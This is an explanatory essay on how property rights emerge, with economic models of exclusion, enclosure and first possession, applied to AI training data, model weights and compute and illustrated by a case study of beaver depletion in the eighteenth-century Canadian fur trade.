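# How property rights in data, model weights and compute are likely to evolve

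## What a property right is, and what is being claimed in AI

A property right is a socially enforced claim to use a thing, exclude others from it, take income from it or sell it. People hold property in land and houses, but also in patents, songs, fishing grounds and radio frequencies. The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) rely on three things whose ownership is partly unsettled: the data a model learns from, the numbers in the trained model (its weights), and the chips that train and run it. Writers, AI developers, chip makers and governments all claim some control over them. How these claims are resolved will affect who can build powerful systems and who can stop a dangerous one.

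Lawyers often compare ownership to a bundle of sticks. In the Hoover Institution's version, the sticks are the right to use an asset (and so to profit from it), the right to keep others from using it, and the right to transfer it. The economist Armen Alchian, writing for Econlib, illustrates complete ownership with an apartment. The owner decides whether to live in it or rent it out, and to whom, keeps all the rent, and may sell at any price a buyer will accept. For most real apartments, these rights are divided among several parties. A tenant lives there and can keep out strangers, and usually the landlord too. The landlord collects the rent and can sell the apartment. A mortgage lender can force a sale if the payments stop, and a city may cap the rent, which Alchian counts as a reduction of the landlord's property right.

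Defenders of the bundle metaphor point to the variety of entitlements in law. Critics reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that ownership has a stable core, at least for land and movable goods, consisting of the rights to use the thing, keep others out and sell it. The bundle is the more useful picture for AI because different parties already hold different rights in the same thing. A customer who pays to send questions to a hosted model uses it without holding its weights, and a startup that rents chips by the hour can use machines it cannot sell.

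Property rights depend on other people to uphold them. *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1967) points out that they play no role in Robinson Crusoe's world, and describes an owner as someone who can expect the community to stop others from interfering. *Private and Common Property Rights* (Ostrom and Hess) likewise defines a property right as an enforceable authority to act. A company's terms of service therefore give it a property right only if it can have them enforced against someone who ignores them.

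### Open access, common, private and state property

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Feeny, Berkes and colleagues, 1990) distinguishes four regimes under which people hold a resource. Under open access, nobody can exclude anyone else, as in many offshore fisheries before the twentieth century. Under common property, a defined group owns the resource, regulates its members' use and excludes outsiders. Japanese coastal fishing communities, for example, hold legally backed exclusive rights to fish local waters. Under private property, a person or company holds the right to exclude others. Under state property, the government decides who gets access, and may close a forest or open a highway to everyone.

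Writers have confused common property with open access for decades. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each takes the whole profit from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Feeny and his co-authors reply that this describes a pasture with no rules about who may graze. Where a community can turn outsiders away and limit its own members, the pasture may last. Demsetz, too, uses "communal ownership" for a right that every member of the community can exercise and nobody can restrict, which is much closer to open access than to the Japanese fisheries.

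Legal property rights can also differ from the control people have in practice. Nepal's government, alarmed at deforestation, nationalised the country's forests in 1957, including many that had belonged to villages. The villagers lost control of nearby woods, the state could not guard them, and people cut what they could before someone else did. Deforestation sped up, and from 1976 the government experimented with returning rights to communities. Conversely, lobster fishers in Maine had no legal title to their territories but kept outsiders away through threats and quiet violence.

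Private title can also fail when the law assigns it at the wrong moment. In 1889 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, so landowners above a shared pool owned their land and the oil they had pumped, but not the oil still underground. Each had a reason to pump fast, which, according to Feeny and colleagues, led to duplicate wells and less oil recovered overall.

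### Rival and non-rival goods

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time as examples. Its example of a non-rival good is a collection of a million labelled images, which any number of firms can use at once without diminishing it.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, distinguishes rivalry, which depends on technology alone, from excludability, which depends on both technology and law. Computer code is non-rival, yet its owner can keep others from it through encryption or a legal ban on copying. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival, but guarding it would cost more than it is worth, so in practice anyone can take it. The exclusion cost is the cost of marking out a claim, monitoring it and keeping others off, and much of the later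 argument depends on its size.

For a rival good the case for exclusion is easy to see, since without it people overuse the thing. For a non-rival good exclusion turns away users who would have cost nobody anything. The usual defence is that somebody had to pay to make it. Romer puts this in a short piece of algebra. Let output be F(A, X), where A stands for non-rival inputs such as a design and X for rival ones such as factories and workers. To double output a firm needs a second factory and a second workforce, but it can use the same design again:

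F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

The same holds for any multiple of X, so F(A, X) = X · ∂F/∂X. This means that if the firm pays each rival input the value of what its last unit adds, those payments use up all the revenue and leave nothing for whoever made the design. To recover the cost of the design, the firm must charge more than its cost of production, and it can do so only if it can keep competitors from copying the design.

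Exclusion also has drawbacks, which Jones and Tonetti model for data that consumers generate, such as driving records. Firms that own such data may hoard it for fear of helping a competitor, even though sharing it would not use it up. In their simulations, consumers who own the data sell it to many firms, and the outcome is close to the best attainable under a broad range of assumptions. This result depends heavily on the assumption, which they acknowledge, that consumers cannot promise to sell to only one firm. If they could, a firm might buy exclusivity, and it would matter less who owned the data initially. The model also concerns by-products of consumption, so it applies only loosely to novels or newspaper archives, which people have to be paid to write.

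### Externalities, bargains and two kinds of rule

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that the person who causes it does not take into account. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the standard example of pollution, in which a factory owner considers the factory's own costs but ignores the neighbours' medical bills, and so produces more than if he had to pay them. The safety of advanced AI raises the same problem, because a developer whose model helped a stranger make a biological weapon would bear only a small part of the loss.

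Sometimes the parties can settle the matter themselves. Suppose cleaner air would let a landlord collect 100 more in rent and would cost the factory 60 in profit. If the landlord pays the factory more than 60 but less than 100 to clean the air, both are better off. Helbling says such a deal requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs, and no important facts known to only one side. In practice, bargaining costs are often high. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, counts among transaction costs finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up the contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. If the smoke drifts over a whole town, the homeowners together might gladly pay the factory to stop, but the cost of organizing them can prevent the deal.

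Data has a transaction cost of its own. A buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and examining it makes copying possible, which is not true of inspecting a used car. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call this problem the verification paradox.

When the law grants a right, it must also decide how to protect it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, drew the distinction that lawyers still use. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing needs the owner's consent, and the owner sets the price. Under a liability rule, they can take or use it without consent if they pay a price set by a court or agency, even if the owner would have held out for more. The same house can fall under both rules, because a private buyer must persuade the owner to sell, while a government building a road can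 take the house and pay compensation. Calabresi and Melamed call a right inalienable when its holder cannot sell it, which may be true of the same house if, for example, the owner is drunk.

The choice between a property rule and a liability rule matters most where bargaining is expensive. A property rule over books would require an AI developer to find every rights holder whose work it wanted and get their permission. Under a liability rule, the developer could train first and pay a fixed fee afterwards, and the two sides would argue over the size of the fee instead. A legal system can also give the right to the copier. This is roughly what happens in the United States when a court finds fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission or payment.

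### What the three inputs physically are

Training data is text, code, images, sound and video, much of it from the open web. A program called a crawler requests a page, the website's server sends a copy just as it would to a reader's browser, and the developer stores that copy with billions of others. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the developer trains a model to predict them. Copying leaves the original intact, so if the author loses anything, it is readers or sales.

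Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, however, that data can lose value through use in ways that resemble rivalry. When exam questions leak into training data, for instance, a model's score on that exam is no longer a good measure of its ability. The ability to exclude others from data depends heavily on where it is stored. Hospital records on a private, encrypted server are easy to withhold, but a blogger cannot take back a post that thousands of machines have already copied.

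Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A training program adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions, then saves them as a set of files. At two bytes per number, a model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes, and a pocket-sized drive can hold several times that. Anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough chips can run the model without needing the original data or repeating the vast computation that produced the weights.

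A single leaked copy is enough to end a developer's control over who has a model, because the first unauthorised holder can pass the file on, each recipient can do the same, and every copy works as well as the original. The developer therefore has to prevent every theft. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a technical paper on networks whose members pool their chips to train a model and then sell access to it, bases its economic argument on this point. Any member who obtains the whole model can run it outside the network, and the paper concludes that the network can then no longer exclude people who do not pay. A court might still recognise the original owners' claim after a leak, but enforcing it against every copy would be harder, as would withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

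Some developers choose not to exclude others and release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes such a release as open access, and contrasts it with a gated release, in which the developer gives the weights to approved parties under contract. It also argues that publishing the weights does not change who controls the training data and the chips. A university can run and modify the model, but it may lack the data and chips to train the next one.

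Compute means the chips, and the hours of their use, that train and run AI models. Its natural unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second performs 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> in an hour, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 28 million chip-hours. With 10,000 such chips, the run would take nearly four months at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A chip working on one company's model cannot work on another's at the same time, and nobody can save an idle hour for later.

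*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies four features that distinguish compute from the other inputs: outsiders can detect it, owners can exclude others from it, it can be counted, and its supply chain has a few bottlenecks. A data centre's owner can rent out computing time while keeping the chips, and can cut off a customer immediately, whereas a developer cannot cut off a stranger who already has the model's weights.

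| Input | Rivalry | Ease of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Non-rival, though contamination can lower its value | Easy on a private server; hard once public |
| Model weights | Non-rival, though running each copy takes compute | Possible while the developer controls every copy; nearly impossible after a leak or open release |
| Compute | Rival | Comparatively easy: chips are physical, countable and concentrated in data centres |

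People are already contesting rights in data, model weights and compute. Authors and publishers have sued AI developers for copying their work. Developers object to distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US government requires licences for exports of advanced chips. In each case, it is unsettled which parts of the bundle of rights will become fixed, who will fix them, and who will benefit. Even a clear right may not benefit the people who did the work. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 paid the original creators, and in the others the money went to publishers, platforms and other intermediaries. Demsetz proposed that new property rights emerge once the gains from taking an externality into account exceed the cost of doing so.

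## When it pays to create a property right

Demsetz's theory compares two quantities. Let G be the gain from internalising an externality, which means making people take it into account, and let C be the cost of doing so, chiefly the exclusion cost. Demsetz argues that a property right develops when

G > C

Suppose a trapper finds a beaver whose pelt is worth 10 now. If he spares it, it will grow and breed, and whoever traps there next year can take pelts worth 15. Ten trappers work the same ground, each equally likely to get there first, so sparing the beaver earns him only 1.5 on average, and he takes it now. With an exclusive right to the ground, he would wait and gain 5. If keeping the other nine away costs 3, the right is worth creating. If pelts sold for a fifth of the price, the beaver would be worth 2 now and 3 next year, and the gain of 1 would not cover the cost of keeping the others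 away.

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that two trappers are enough to cause the problem, since sparing the beaver then returns 7.5 on average, which is still less than 10. The example also leaves out interest. At 10 per cent, 15 next year is worth about 13.6 today, so the gain is 3.6 and the right still pays. At 20 per cent, the gain falls to 2.5, which is less than the right costs.

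Demsetz's example was the fur trade around Quebec, but he meant the theory to apply generally. G usually rises because new technology or new markets make a resource more valuable. The Hoover Institution's *Where Do Property Rights Come From?* gives the example of internet names, which were not worth fighting over when the internet had few users. People can also give up property rights when a resource loses value. When tractors replaced horses, owners turned many of the animals loose on public land, because a horse with no work was worth less than its feed.

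The cost of guarding a resource, C, depends on the resource and on the means available to guard it. Demsetz observes that nomadic peoples generally treat weapons and pottery as private property, since a family can watch over them as it goes about its day. Where farmers must leave a field for several years to recover, they tend to own the crop but not the land, because guarding an empty field takes effort and yields nothing. Technology can lower the cost, as barbed wire did for grazing land. Satellites can now show whether a boat is fishing where it has no right to.

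The condition predicts that some right will appear, but not which kind. Demsetz allows that one community may prefer state ownership and another private ownership. He describes legal and moral change as partly hit-and-miss, without assuming that people set out to solve an externality. He expects arrangements that handle new costs and benefits well to last, at least in societies that care a great deal about efficiency. This makes the theory hard to refute. If a valuable resource stays open to all, a defender can always reply that exclusion must have cost more than it seemed to. A fair test needs measures of G and C that do not depend on whether a right appeared.

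### How much enforcement to pay for

Demsetz's condition gives a yes or a no, whereas people in practice also decide how much enforcement to pay for. Anderson and Hill (1975), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, treated defining and enforcing rights as a productive activity like any other. People carry it on until the benefit of a little more effort no longer exceeds its cost. If e is the amount of effort, B(e) its total benefit and K(e) its total cost, they stop where marginal benefit equals marginal cost:

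B′(e) = K′(e)

Suppose a day's patrol costs a trapper 4. The first day each month prevents the theft of pelts worth 12, the second 6 and the third 3. He patrols for two days and puts up with the thefts that a third would prevent. If the price of pelts doubles, the third day saves him 6, so he patrols for three. A right can therefore be more or less secure, and a higher price often makes it worth securing further.

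Anderson and Hill later applied this to the American colonies in *The Role of Private Property in the History of American Agriculture, 1776-1976* (1976). Good farmland was scarce in New England and people settled close together, so disputes were likely, and the colonists developed a system for surveying land and recording its owners. Around Chesapeake Bay, good land was plentiful and rivers gave most of it access to transport, and precise rights developed more slowly. The contrast fits the theory, but the two regions also differed in religion, crops and patterns of settlement, and comparing two cases cannot separate these causes.

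The same reasoning applies to attempts to change the law. How much a group spends on lobbying or lawsuits depends on what the new rule would be worth to it and on its chance of success. Because each group considers only its own benefits and costs, Anderson and Hill expect too little effort where a new rule would help many people who did not pay for it, and too much where it would merely move a right from one owner to another.

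### Races to claim

The prospect of a property right can set off a race to claim it. Economists define rent as what a resource yields beyond the cost of the labour and equipment used on it. Under open access, overuse dissipates the rent. Anderson and Hill (1981), in *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, warn that creating a private right may turn out no better, because claimants can afford to spend up to the whole gain on winning it. In the beaver example, a right that brings a gain of 5 and costs 3 to police leaves a net gain of 2. If the ten trappers together spend 2 trying to claim the ground first, nothing is left.

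Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* describes a case where the law gives land to whoever occupies it first. Farmers in the East earn 200 a year from their labour and equipment. What they could earn on an empty plot in the West rises by 10 each year and will eventually reach 200. The best plan is to leave the plot empty until that year and then move. But a farmer who waits that long will find it occupied, because somebody else will have moved a year early, accepting a loss of 10 to own the land from then on. Knowing this, a third farmer would move two years early, and so on.

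With interest at 10 per cent, the race continues until someone moves ten years before the best date. The extra income from the plot in all the years after that date is worth 1,100, valued at that date. The income given up during the ten years before it, with interest, also comes to 1,100. The winner has a productive farm, but the income lost by moving early cancels the entire gain to society.

This result holds only if all claimants are alike. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Rights and Property Law*, explain that a claimant with lower costs only has to beat the next-best rival, and keeps the difference in their costs. If one farmer could earn only 180 in the East, he could move just before the others and still gain 20 a year. If everyone knows who has the advantage, the others may not race at all.

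A rush can also produce useful information. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, a study of water claims in the western United States, finds that early claimants did not know the best places to divert water, and that later claimants learned from each earlier claim. A rush gave claimants no reason for waste as long as searching revealed what a site was like, conditions were stable and others recognised the claims. According to *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, economists' early models of open access likewise predicted that users would dissipate all the rent, but later theory and observation found that some of it survives. Haddock's total loss is therefore best read as an upper limit.

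The size of the loss also depends on how a government hands out a right. Bidders in an auction may offer the full value of the right, but their money goes to the seller and isn't wasted. In the 1960s Britain's Ministry of Power instead awarded North Sea oil licences partly on how much exploration each company promised, and pressed applicants to promise more. The minister put the cost of the agreed minimum programmes at £80 million or more. Anderson and Hill argue that this led companies to drill too many wells too soon. They blame the incentives of officials, who would have kept little or none of the money from an auction. Settlers on the American frontier had better incentives when they formed claims clubs to register one another's land before the government opened it to settlement. They kept the requirements for a claim light because they themselves benefited from any effort saved.

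Lueck and Miceli point out that auctions also cost money, because the state must first establish and police its own right to the asset. They add that the state cannot auction an invention that nobody has thought of yet.

### When private enforcement goes too far

Even without a race, enforcing a right can benefit its owner and leave society poorer. In *The Social Efficiency of Private Decisions to Enforce Property Rights*, de Meza and Gould (1992) showed that private decisions in a competitive economy can lead to more or less enforcement than is socially efficient. *A Model of Enclosures* (Baker and Conning, 2023) builds on this work and identifies two effects that a person who fences open land ignores. The people who used the land before lose out, but total output can rise if some workers move from open land, which attracts too many of them, to fenced land where they produce more.

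In a simple example based on their equations, each plot of open land yields 27, all of which goes to the people who work it, and fencing does not make the land more productive. On fenced land, competition gives workers two thirds of the output and the owner one third. The first person to fence a plot earns a rent of only 4, because he must pay workers enough to keep them from leaving for open land. Once all the land is fenced, they have nowhere else to go, and the rent rises to 9. If fencing costs 3 a plot, people will fence every plot. Owners then gain 6 a plot after paying for the fence, workers lose 9, and society is 3 worse off.

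If fencing costs 6, nobody wants to fence first, but each person will fence if he expects the others to. A small change in expectations could then tip a whole region from open to private land. Baker and Conning call this sudden shift a cascade and find that it can happen even where fencing makes land less productive.

When fencing makes the land much more productive, the danger is instead that owners will fence too little, because they do not capture all of the gains. If workers receive two thirds of the output, the turning point is an improvement of 50 per cent. Above that, each new enclosure draws in workers and raises wages, which makes the next one less profitable.

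Requiring owners to compensate the people they displace would prevent the wasteful fencing in the example. It could also block useful enclosures, because an owner who pays for all the losses but receives only part of the benefit may not go ahead. In the model, private and social interests coincide when owners pay full compensation and the users of the remaining open land control who may enter it, but either measure alone can make matters worse.

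Enforcement can also move a problem elsewhere. *Private enforcement and social efficiency* (Anderson and Bandiera, 2005) finds that when rich owners pay for protection, they deflect thieves towards less valuable property. The rich owners consider the thefts they avoid but not the extra thefts that others suffer.

*Coase's Penguin, or Linux and the Nature of the Firm* restates Demsetz's condition in terms of society as a whole, so that property emerges if having none costs society more than setting up a property system would. This is a sensible standard for judging whether a right is worth having, but it is weaker as a prediction, because the people who set up property rights respond to their own gains and costs.

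### Goods that can be copied

The beaver argument depends on depletion, so it does not apply to non-rival goods. When Demsetz extended his theory to patents and copyright, he relied instead on the need to reward originators, which Romer's algebra also shows. The gain from excluding others is then the value of work that would not otherwise exist.

Exclusion now has a second cost besides C, because it turns away users who would have cost nobody anything. Let I be the value people get from works that exist only because of the right, less the cost of making them. Let B be the value of the uses that the right blocks of works that would have existed anyway. The right benefits society when

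I > B + C

Suppose a manual costs 20 to write and nothing to copy, and nine people would pay 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1 for it. If everyone can copy it freely, the writer earns nothing, so a writer who needs the money will not write it. With an exclusive right, the writer's best single price is 5. Five people buy, the writer collects 25, and the buyers value their copies at 35 in total. After subtracting 20 for the writing and, say, 4 for enforcement, society is 11 better off than with no manual.

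Now suppose the manual already exists, or a university would have paid for it anyway. The right then creates nothing new. It shuts out four people who would together have got 10 in value from free copies, and it still costs 4 to enforce, so society loses 14. The owner still gains 21 and so has good reason to campaign for the right. As with the fenced land, much of that gain is value that other people would have enjoyed without the right.

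Some worthwhile works would also not be produced even with an exclusive right. If the manual cost 30 to write, it would still be worth writing, because its nine readers value it at 45 in total. But no single price would bring in enough to cover the cost. The manual would need a grant, or a seller who could charge different readers different prices.

Haddock accepts a first-come rule for inventions because a government cannot assign rights in advance to something nobody can yet describe. He also supports the law's limits on how long such rights last. A shorter term reduces the creator's reward, but it gives excluded users access sooner. Rights in ideas can attract wasteful competition too. When a new medicine succeeds, rival firms may spend heavily on versions that differ only trivially from it.

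Model weights are expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so the incentive argument for property rights applies to them with some force. How well it applies to training data depends on the source. A newspaper has to pay its reporters, whereas most people who post on a forum expect no payment and would probably have posted anyway. The argument can justify rights in text that already exists only by their effect on what people write in future. Compute is rival, so the case for property rights in it doesn't depend on the incentive argument.

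There may also be reason to restrict copying if strangers could use a model to hurt people, since keeping it exclusive would prevent some of the harm. Demsetz's condition covers this, because G includes harmful effects as well as beneficial ones. But if most of the harm falls on others, the developer will spend too little on security unless the law makes it pay for the damage.

### Four questions to ask of a resource

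When an asset becomes more valuable, owners have more to gain from a property right, but thieves also have more to gain from violating it. Lueck and Miceli credit this point to John Umbeck, an economist who studied the California gold rush. If an asset is worth R and enforcement costs C(R), the right is worth R − C(R), so if the cost rises faster than the value, a right may never form. In the beaver example, doubling the price raises the gain from 5 to 10. If it also attracts enough poachers to raise the cost of policing from 3 to 11, the net value of the right falls from 2 to −1. American bison became much more valuable once a market for their hides developed, yet nobody established rights to the wild herds, and hunters nearly exterminated them.

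*Has exclusion become cheaper?* This is a more reliable sign, because whatever a resource is worth, a right to it is more likely when keeping people out costs less. A better fence, a tracking device or a code that stops people copying software may lower that cost. Technology can also raise it, as the file-sharing service Napster did by making music easy to copy. Any fall in the cost of exclusion should therefore be judged after allowing for people's new ways of getting in.

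A property right is harder to create when many claimants must agree to it. Demsetz imagines a farmer who is willing to pay an engineer to stop building a dam on communal land. The engineer can speak only for himself, and another engineer could take up the work the next day. If the land had a single owner, the farmer could settle the matter with that person. Differences between claimants also matter. Lueck and Miceli report that agreements often fail because the parties have different information or different stakes, and each must expect to gain. People who do well under open access may resist any change. Rights to whole underground oil reservoirs took nearly a century to develop, even as oil became far more valuable. A developer assembling training data may need to deal with millions of authors, while the chips in a data centre often have a single owner.

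*Who will enforce the right?* Rosolino Candela, writing for Econlib in 2021, asks why hunters around Quebec did not fight when furs became more valuable. He argues that Demsetz assumed, without saying so, that rules already made violence unrewarding. Candela and Vincent Geloso studied French settlers and the Mi'kmaq people around the Bay of Fundy, where both groups relied heavily on consensus and their councils had no power to coerce. A faction that wanted a fight could not easily shift the burden onto everyone else, and the two groups traded.

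Haddock takes the harsher view that first possession is a civilised form of rule by the strongest. Native Americans occupied the interior of the United States first, but they could not enforce their claims because the government did not recognise them as legal owners. Demsetz later gave the state a larger role, broadening his theory in 2002 to cover private property that arises when the state enforces contracts (Landa 2014, *Emergence of Sago Palms as Private Property*).

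An enforcer has its own interests, so it may create a right that fails Demsetz's test or refuse one that passes it. For example, transferable rights to landing slots at American airports emerged in the 1980s only after the Secretary of Transportation and the Office of Management and Budget agreed to them.

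## Fur trapping in eighteenth-century Canada

Demsetz took his main example from two anthropologists. Early in the twentieth century, Frank Speck reported that Indigenous families on the Labrador Peninsula had long owned hunting land. Eleanor Leacock then studied the Montagnais, who lived around Quebec, and in 1954 linked such ownership to the sale of furs to Europeans. Feit (1991), in *Gifts of the Land*, calls this probably the most widely cited example of how the world economy changed a hunting people. The economists Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis examined a different part of the trade, using the accounts of the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm that bought furs at posts around the bay. There the price of beaver more than doubled, and hunters depleted the animals around two of the three posts studied.

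### The hunting grounds around Quebec

In Demsetz's account, people at first hunted mainly for food and needed few furs. Each kill left less for the next hunter, but the loss was too small to be worth preventing. The Jesuit missionary Paul Le Jeune spent the winter of 1633–34 with a Montagnais party, and Leacock found no sign of private land in Le Jeune's record or in another Jesuit's from 1647–48. By the early 1700s, groups in the area were allotting themselves squares of land about two leagues (five or six miles) on a side, though at first only temporarily. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking their grounds by carving their crests into trees, and by the middle of the century the boundaries were fairly stable. The oldest and most complete territories lay near the earliest centres of the fur trade.

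In Demsetz's terms, the fur trade raised the gain from a property right in hunting land, and the animals' habits kept its cost down. Forest animals such as beaver stay within a small area, so a family that spares some can expect to find them there next year. Speck described families who divided their land into quarters, hunted a different one each year, and kept a central tract in reserve for bad seasons. Demsetz finds no private hunting land on the southwestern plains, as his theory predicts. The animals there wandered over great distances, and none was worth as much as beaver until Europeans brought cattle.

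Le Jeune observed the Montagnais after the fur trade had begun, so his account can't serve as a pre-trade baseline. Gadacz notes in *Montagnais Hunting Dynamics in Historicoecological Perspective* that the trade had already influenced the region for at least seventy years before the main written accounts begin. If Le Jeune was right that the Montagnais had no private land, decades of trade had not yet produced any.

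Speck thought family hunting territories were older than the fur trade. Speck and Eiseley (1939) quote a sceptic who said the Sekani of the upper Peace River had divided their land among families only in the previous hundred years, after the trade forced them to disperse. But Scott, in *Family Territories, Community Territories*, cites a journal from the late 1600s, when English traders had only recently reached James Bay. It describes Cree hunters meeting every spring and autumn to settle where each family would hunt. Scott reports that anthropologists have moved towards Speck's view.

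*Historical Perspectives on Family Hunting Territories in Eastern James Bay*, Morantz's study of company records that begin in the 1730s, provides the most detailed evidence. In 1745 a hunter told the head of the Eastmain post that he had killed no marten all winter because another man had claimed them all. He had lived on caribou and rabbits instead. The owner's right thus covered animals hunted for their fur and left food animals open to everyone. Morantz concludes that the records start too late to show whether the trade created this system. They do undermine parts of Leacock's explanation, which was that family territories could not develop until hunters could buy food at a store and live in smaller groups. The James Bay Cree had territories a century before they relied on store food, and their winter groups did not shrink. Morantz ruled out all the causes that anthropologists had proposed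 except the importance of beaver pelts.

Scholars also dispute whether these rights were private property. Trosper (2022), in *Economists and American Indian Private Property*, argues that they were not and that Demsetz's story is therefore false. A family chose a steward who knew the land well and controlled access to it. The steward could not sell or lease the land without the community's consent, and had to share the income with relatives and people in need. This is a good objection to the word "private", but a weaker objection to the claim that people created a right to exclude others, since a right to exclude need not include a right to sell. The Cree arrangement is best described as common property of the band, within which each family had first claim to the furs on its own ground.

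### Estimating the number of beaver

Carlos and Lewis studied mostly the lands west of the bay, so their results do not directly contradict Leacock's. They ask whether a higher price led hunters to conserve beaver or to kill more of them, a question that cannot be answered from the Quebec evidence.

Nobody counted beaver in the eighteenth century. Carlos and Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, instead simulated the populations around three posts: Fort Albany, York Factory and Fort Churchill. The company recorded how many pelts it bought each year, in an unbroken series from 1700 at Fort Albany and from 1716 at York Factory. To work out what these harvests did to the stock, they used the logistic model, a standard description of how animal populations grow. If X is the number of beaver and H the number killed in a year, the population changes by

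ΔX = aX − bX² − H

The first term reflects the fact that more beaver have more young. The second reflects crowding, which slows growth until the population reaches its upper limit of a/b. Carlos and Lewis based their values for the growth rate and the upper limit largely on modern studies of beaver and on field reports from Ontario.

A beaver population grows fastest when it is at half its upper limit. Hunters can take that year's growth indefinitely without shrinking the population, and this harvest is called the maximum sustained yield. Suppose a region can hold 400,000 beaver and a is 0.2. At 200,000 beaver, the population grows by 20,000 a year, which is the maximum sustained yield. At 100,000, it grows by only 15,000. If hunters still take 20,000, the population falls by 5,000 in the first year and by more each year after that.

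The price of beaver depended on European fashion. Felt made from beaver wool kept its shape and resisted water, so hatters prized it. Carlos and Lewis report that the average pelt sold in Britain for about 5 shillings in 1713, usually for 7 to 9 between 1723 and 1745, and for more than 12 in most years from 1750 to 1763.

Hunters received more of this increase when the company had a competitor. At Fort Albany, an index of the European goods that hunters received for their furs stayed near 70 until 1731. It jumped to 81 in 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye entered the region, and then kept rising. At York Factory, the index jumped in 1738, when he set up a post in that area.

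Carlos and Lewis found that when fur prices rose, total harvests grew and hunters spent a larger share of their earnings on luxuries such as tobacco and cloth. Some historians had argued that hunters would bring in fewer furs at higher prices because they wanted only a fixed quantity of European goods.

The harvests fell after the 1740s. York Factory bought an average of 34,300 beaver a year from 1740 to 1743, but only 18,000 in the 1750s and 15,500 in the 1760s. Fort Albany bought nearly 23,000 a year in 1748 and 1749, fewer than 6,000 in 1756, and 3,600 in 1770. In the simulations, beaver stocks stayed near the level of maximum sustained yield until the 1730s and then fell to about half that level.

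Fort Churchill had no French competition. Prices there were more stable, and Carlos and Lewis found no sign of overhunting. The simulated stock declined somewhat at all three posts, but a decline does not always mean overhunting. A barely hunted population starts near its upper limit and has to shrink before it reaches the size at which it grows fastest.

These figures are less certain than they look. In *Book Review*, Stephen (2012) criticizes Carlos and Lewis's 2010 book *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* for assuming a predictable relationship between the furs the company bought and the animals hunters killed. The objection matters most at the two posts with French competition, because sales to the French would also have reduced the company's purchases. But such sales cannot easily explain the whole pattern. Purchases at York Factory rose in the early 1740s, just after the French had opened several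 posts nearby, and fell only later, as one would expect if hunters had first killed more beaver and then run short.

In a review of the same book, *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, Binnema (2012) points out that it wrongly says beaver have no important predators apart from humans. If the simulation leaves out deaths from other predators, it probably overstates population growth and understates the depletion. Binnema still considers the book perhaps the most important on the region's fur trade in a generation, and notes that its findings on overhunting agree with other recent work. The finding of depletion seems sound, though the estimate of half the best level is only approximate.

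### Why hunters did not keep others out

Because pelts were worth more than twice as much, Demsetz's theory would predict stronger rights to beaver. People around the bay recognised trespass. Outsiders could not take furs from another group's land to sell, but they could hunt there for food, including beaver. Carlos and Lewis call this the Good Samaritan principle and credit it to McManus's *An Economic Analysis of Indian Behavior in the North American Fur Trade* (1972). A related custom required people to give food and shelter to any visitor to their camp.

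The exception for hunger weakened a trapper's reason to spare an animal. In the earlier example, a beaver is worth 10 now and 15 next year, so a trapper with an exclusive right will wait. If there is a chance p that a hungry visitor eats the beaver first and the trapper gets nothing, waiting is worth 15(1 − p), which is more than 10 only if p is below one third. Doubling the price of pelts does not change this threshold, because it doubles the value of both waiting and killing the beaver now. A higher price therefore could not restore the incentive to wait, and it made every beaver killed today more profitable.

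The owner lost less under the rule that Leacock recorded near Quebec, because a starving hunter who ate someone else's beaver had to leave the fur and the tail. The owner might recover the pelt, but still lost the animal's future young. It must also have been hard to tell from tracks in the snow whether a stranger had been hungry. Hill (2010), in *Review of Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, likewise says that customs allowing people to hunt for survival made it hard to establish and enforce rights to beaver.

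Hunters had good reason to keep the exception. Le Jeune's companions depended on moose, which they could catch easily only in deep snow, and little snow fell early that winter. Gadacz estimates from the diary that they ate about 1,450 calories per person per day in the periods with usable records, when they needed about 4,800. A family that short of food needed to hunt wherever it could find some, and it let others do the same. The exception was a form of insurance, and a family that closed its land completely would have risked losing access to other families' land when it was hungry.

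Demsetz's condition is consistent with this if the cost of exclusion includes the lost insurance. A fair test needs evidence of that cost that does not depend on whether a property right appeared. Le Jeune's diary provides such evidence, but it covers a single winter, a century earlier and far to the southeast.

### A single buyer instead of an owner

Nobody owned the beaver around Fort Churchill more securely than those around the other two posts, but the number of buyers differed. In *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade*, Carlos and Lewis (1999) compared the Hudson's Bay Company's prices with those that would have earned it the most over the long run from a resource it could exhaust. They found its behaviour consistent with seeking that long-run profit at all three posts.

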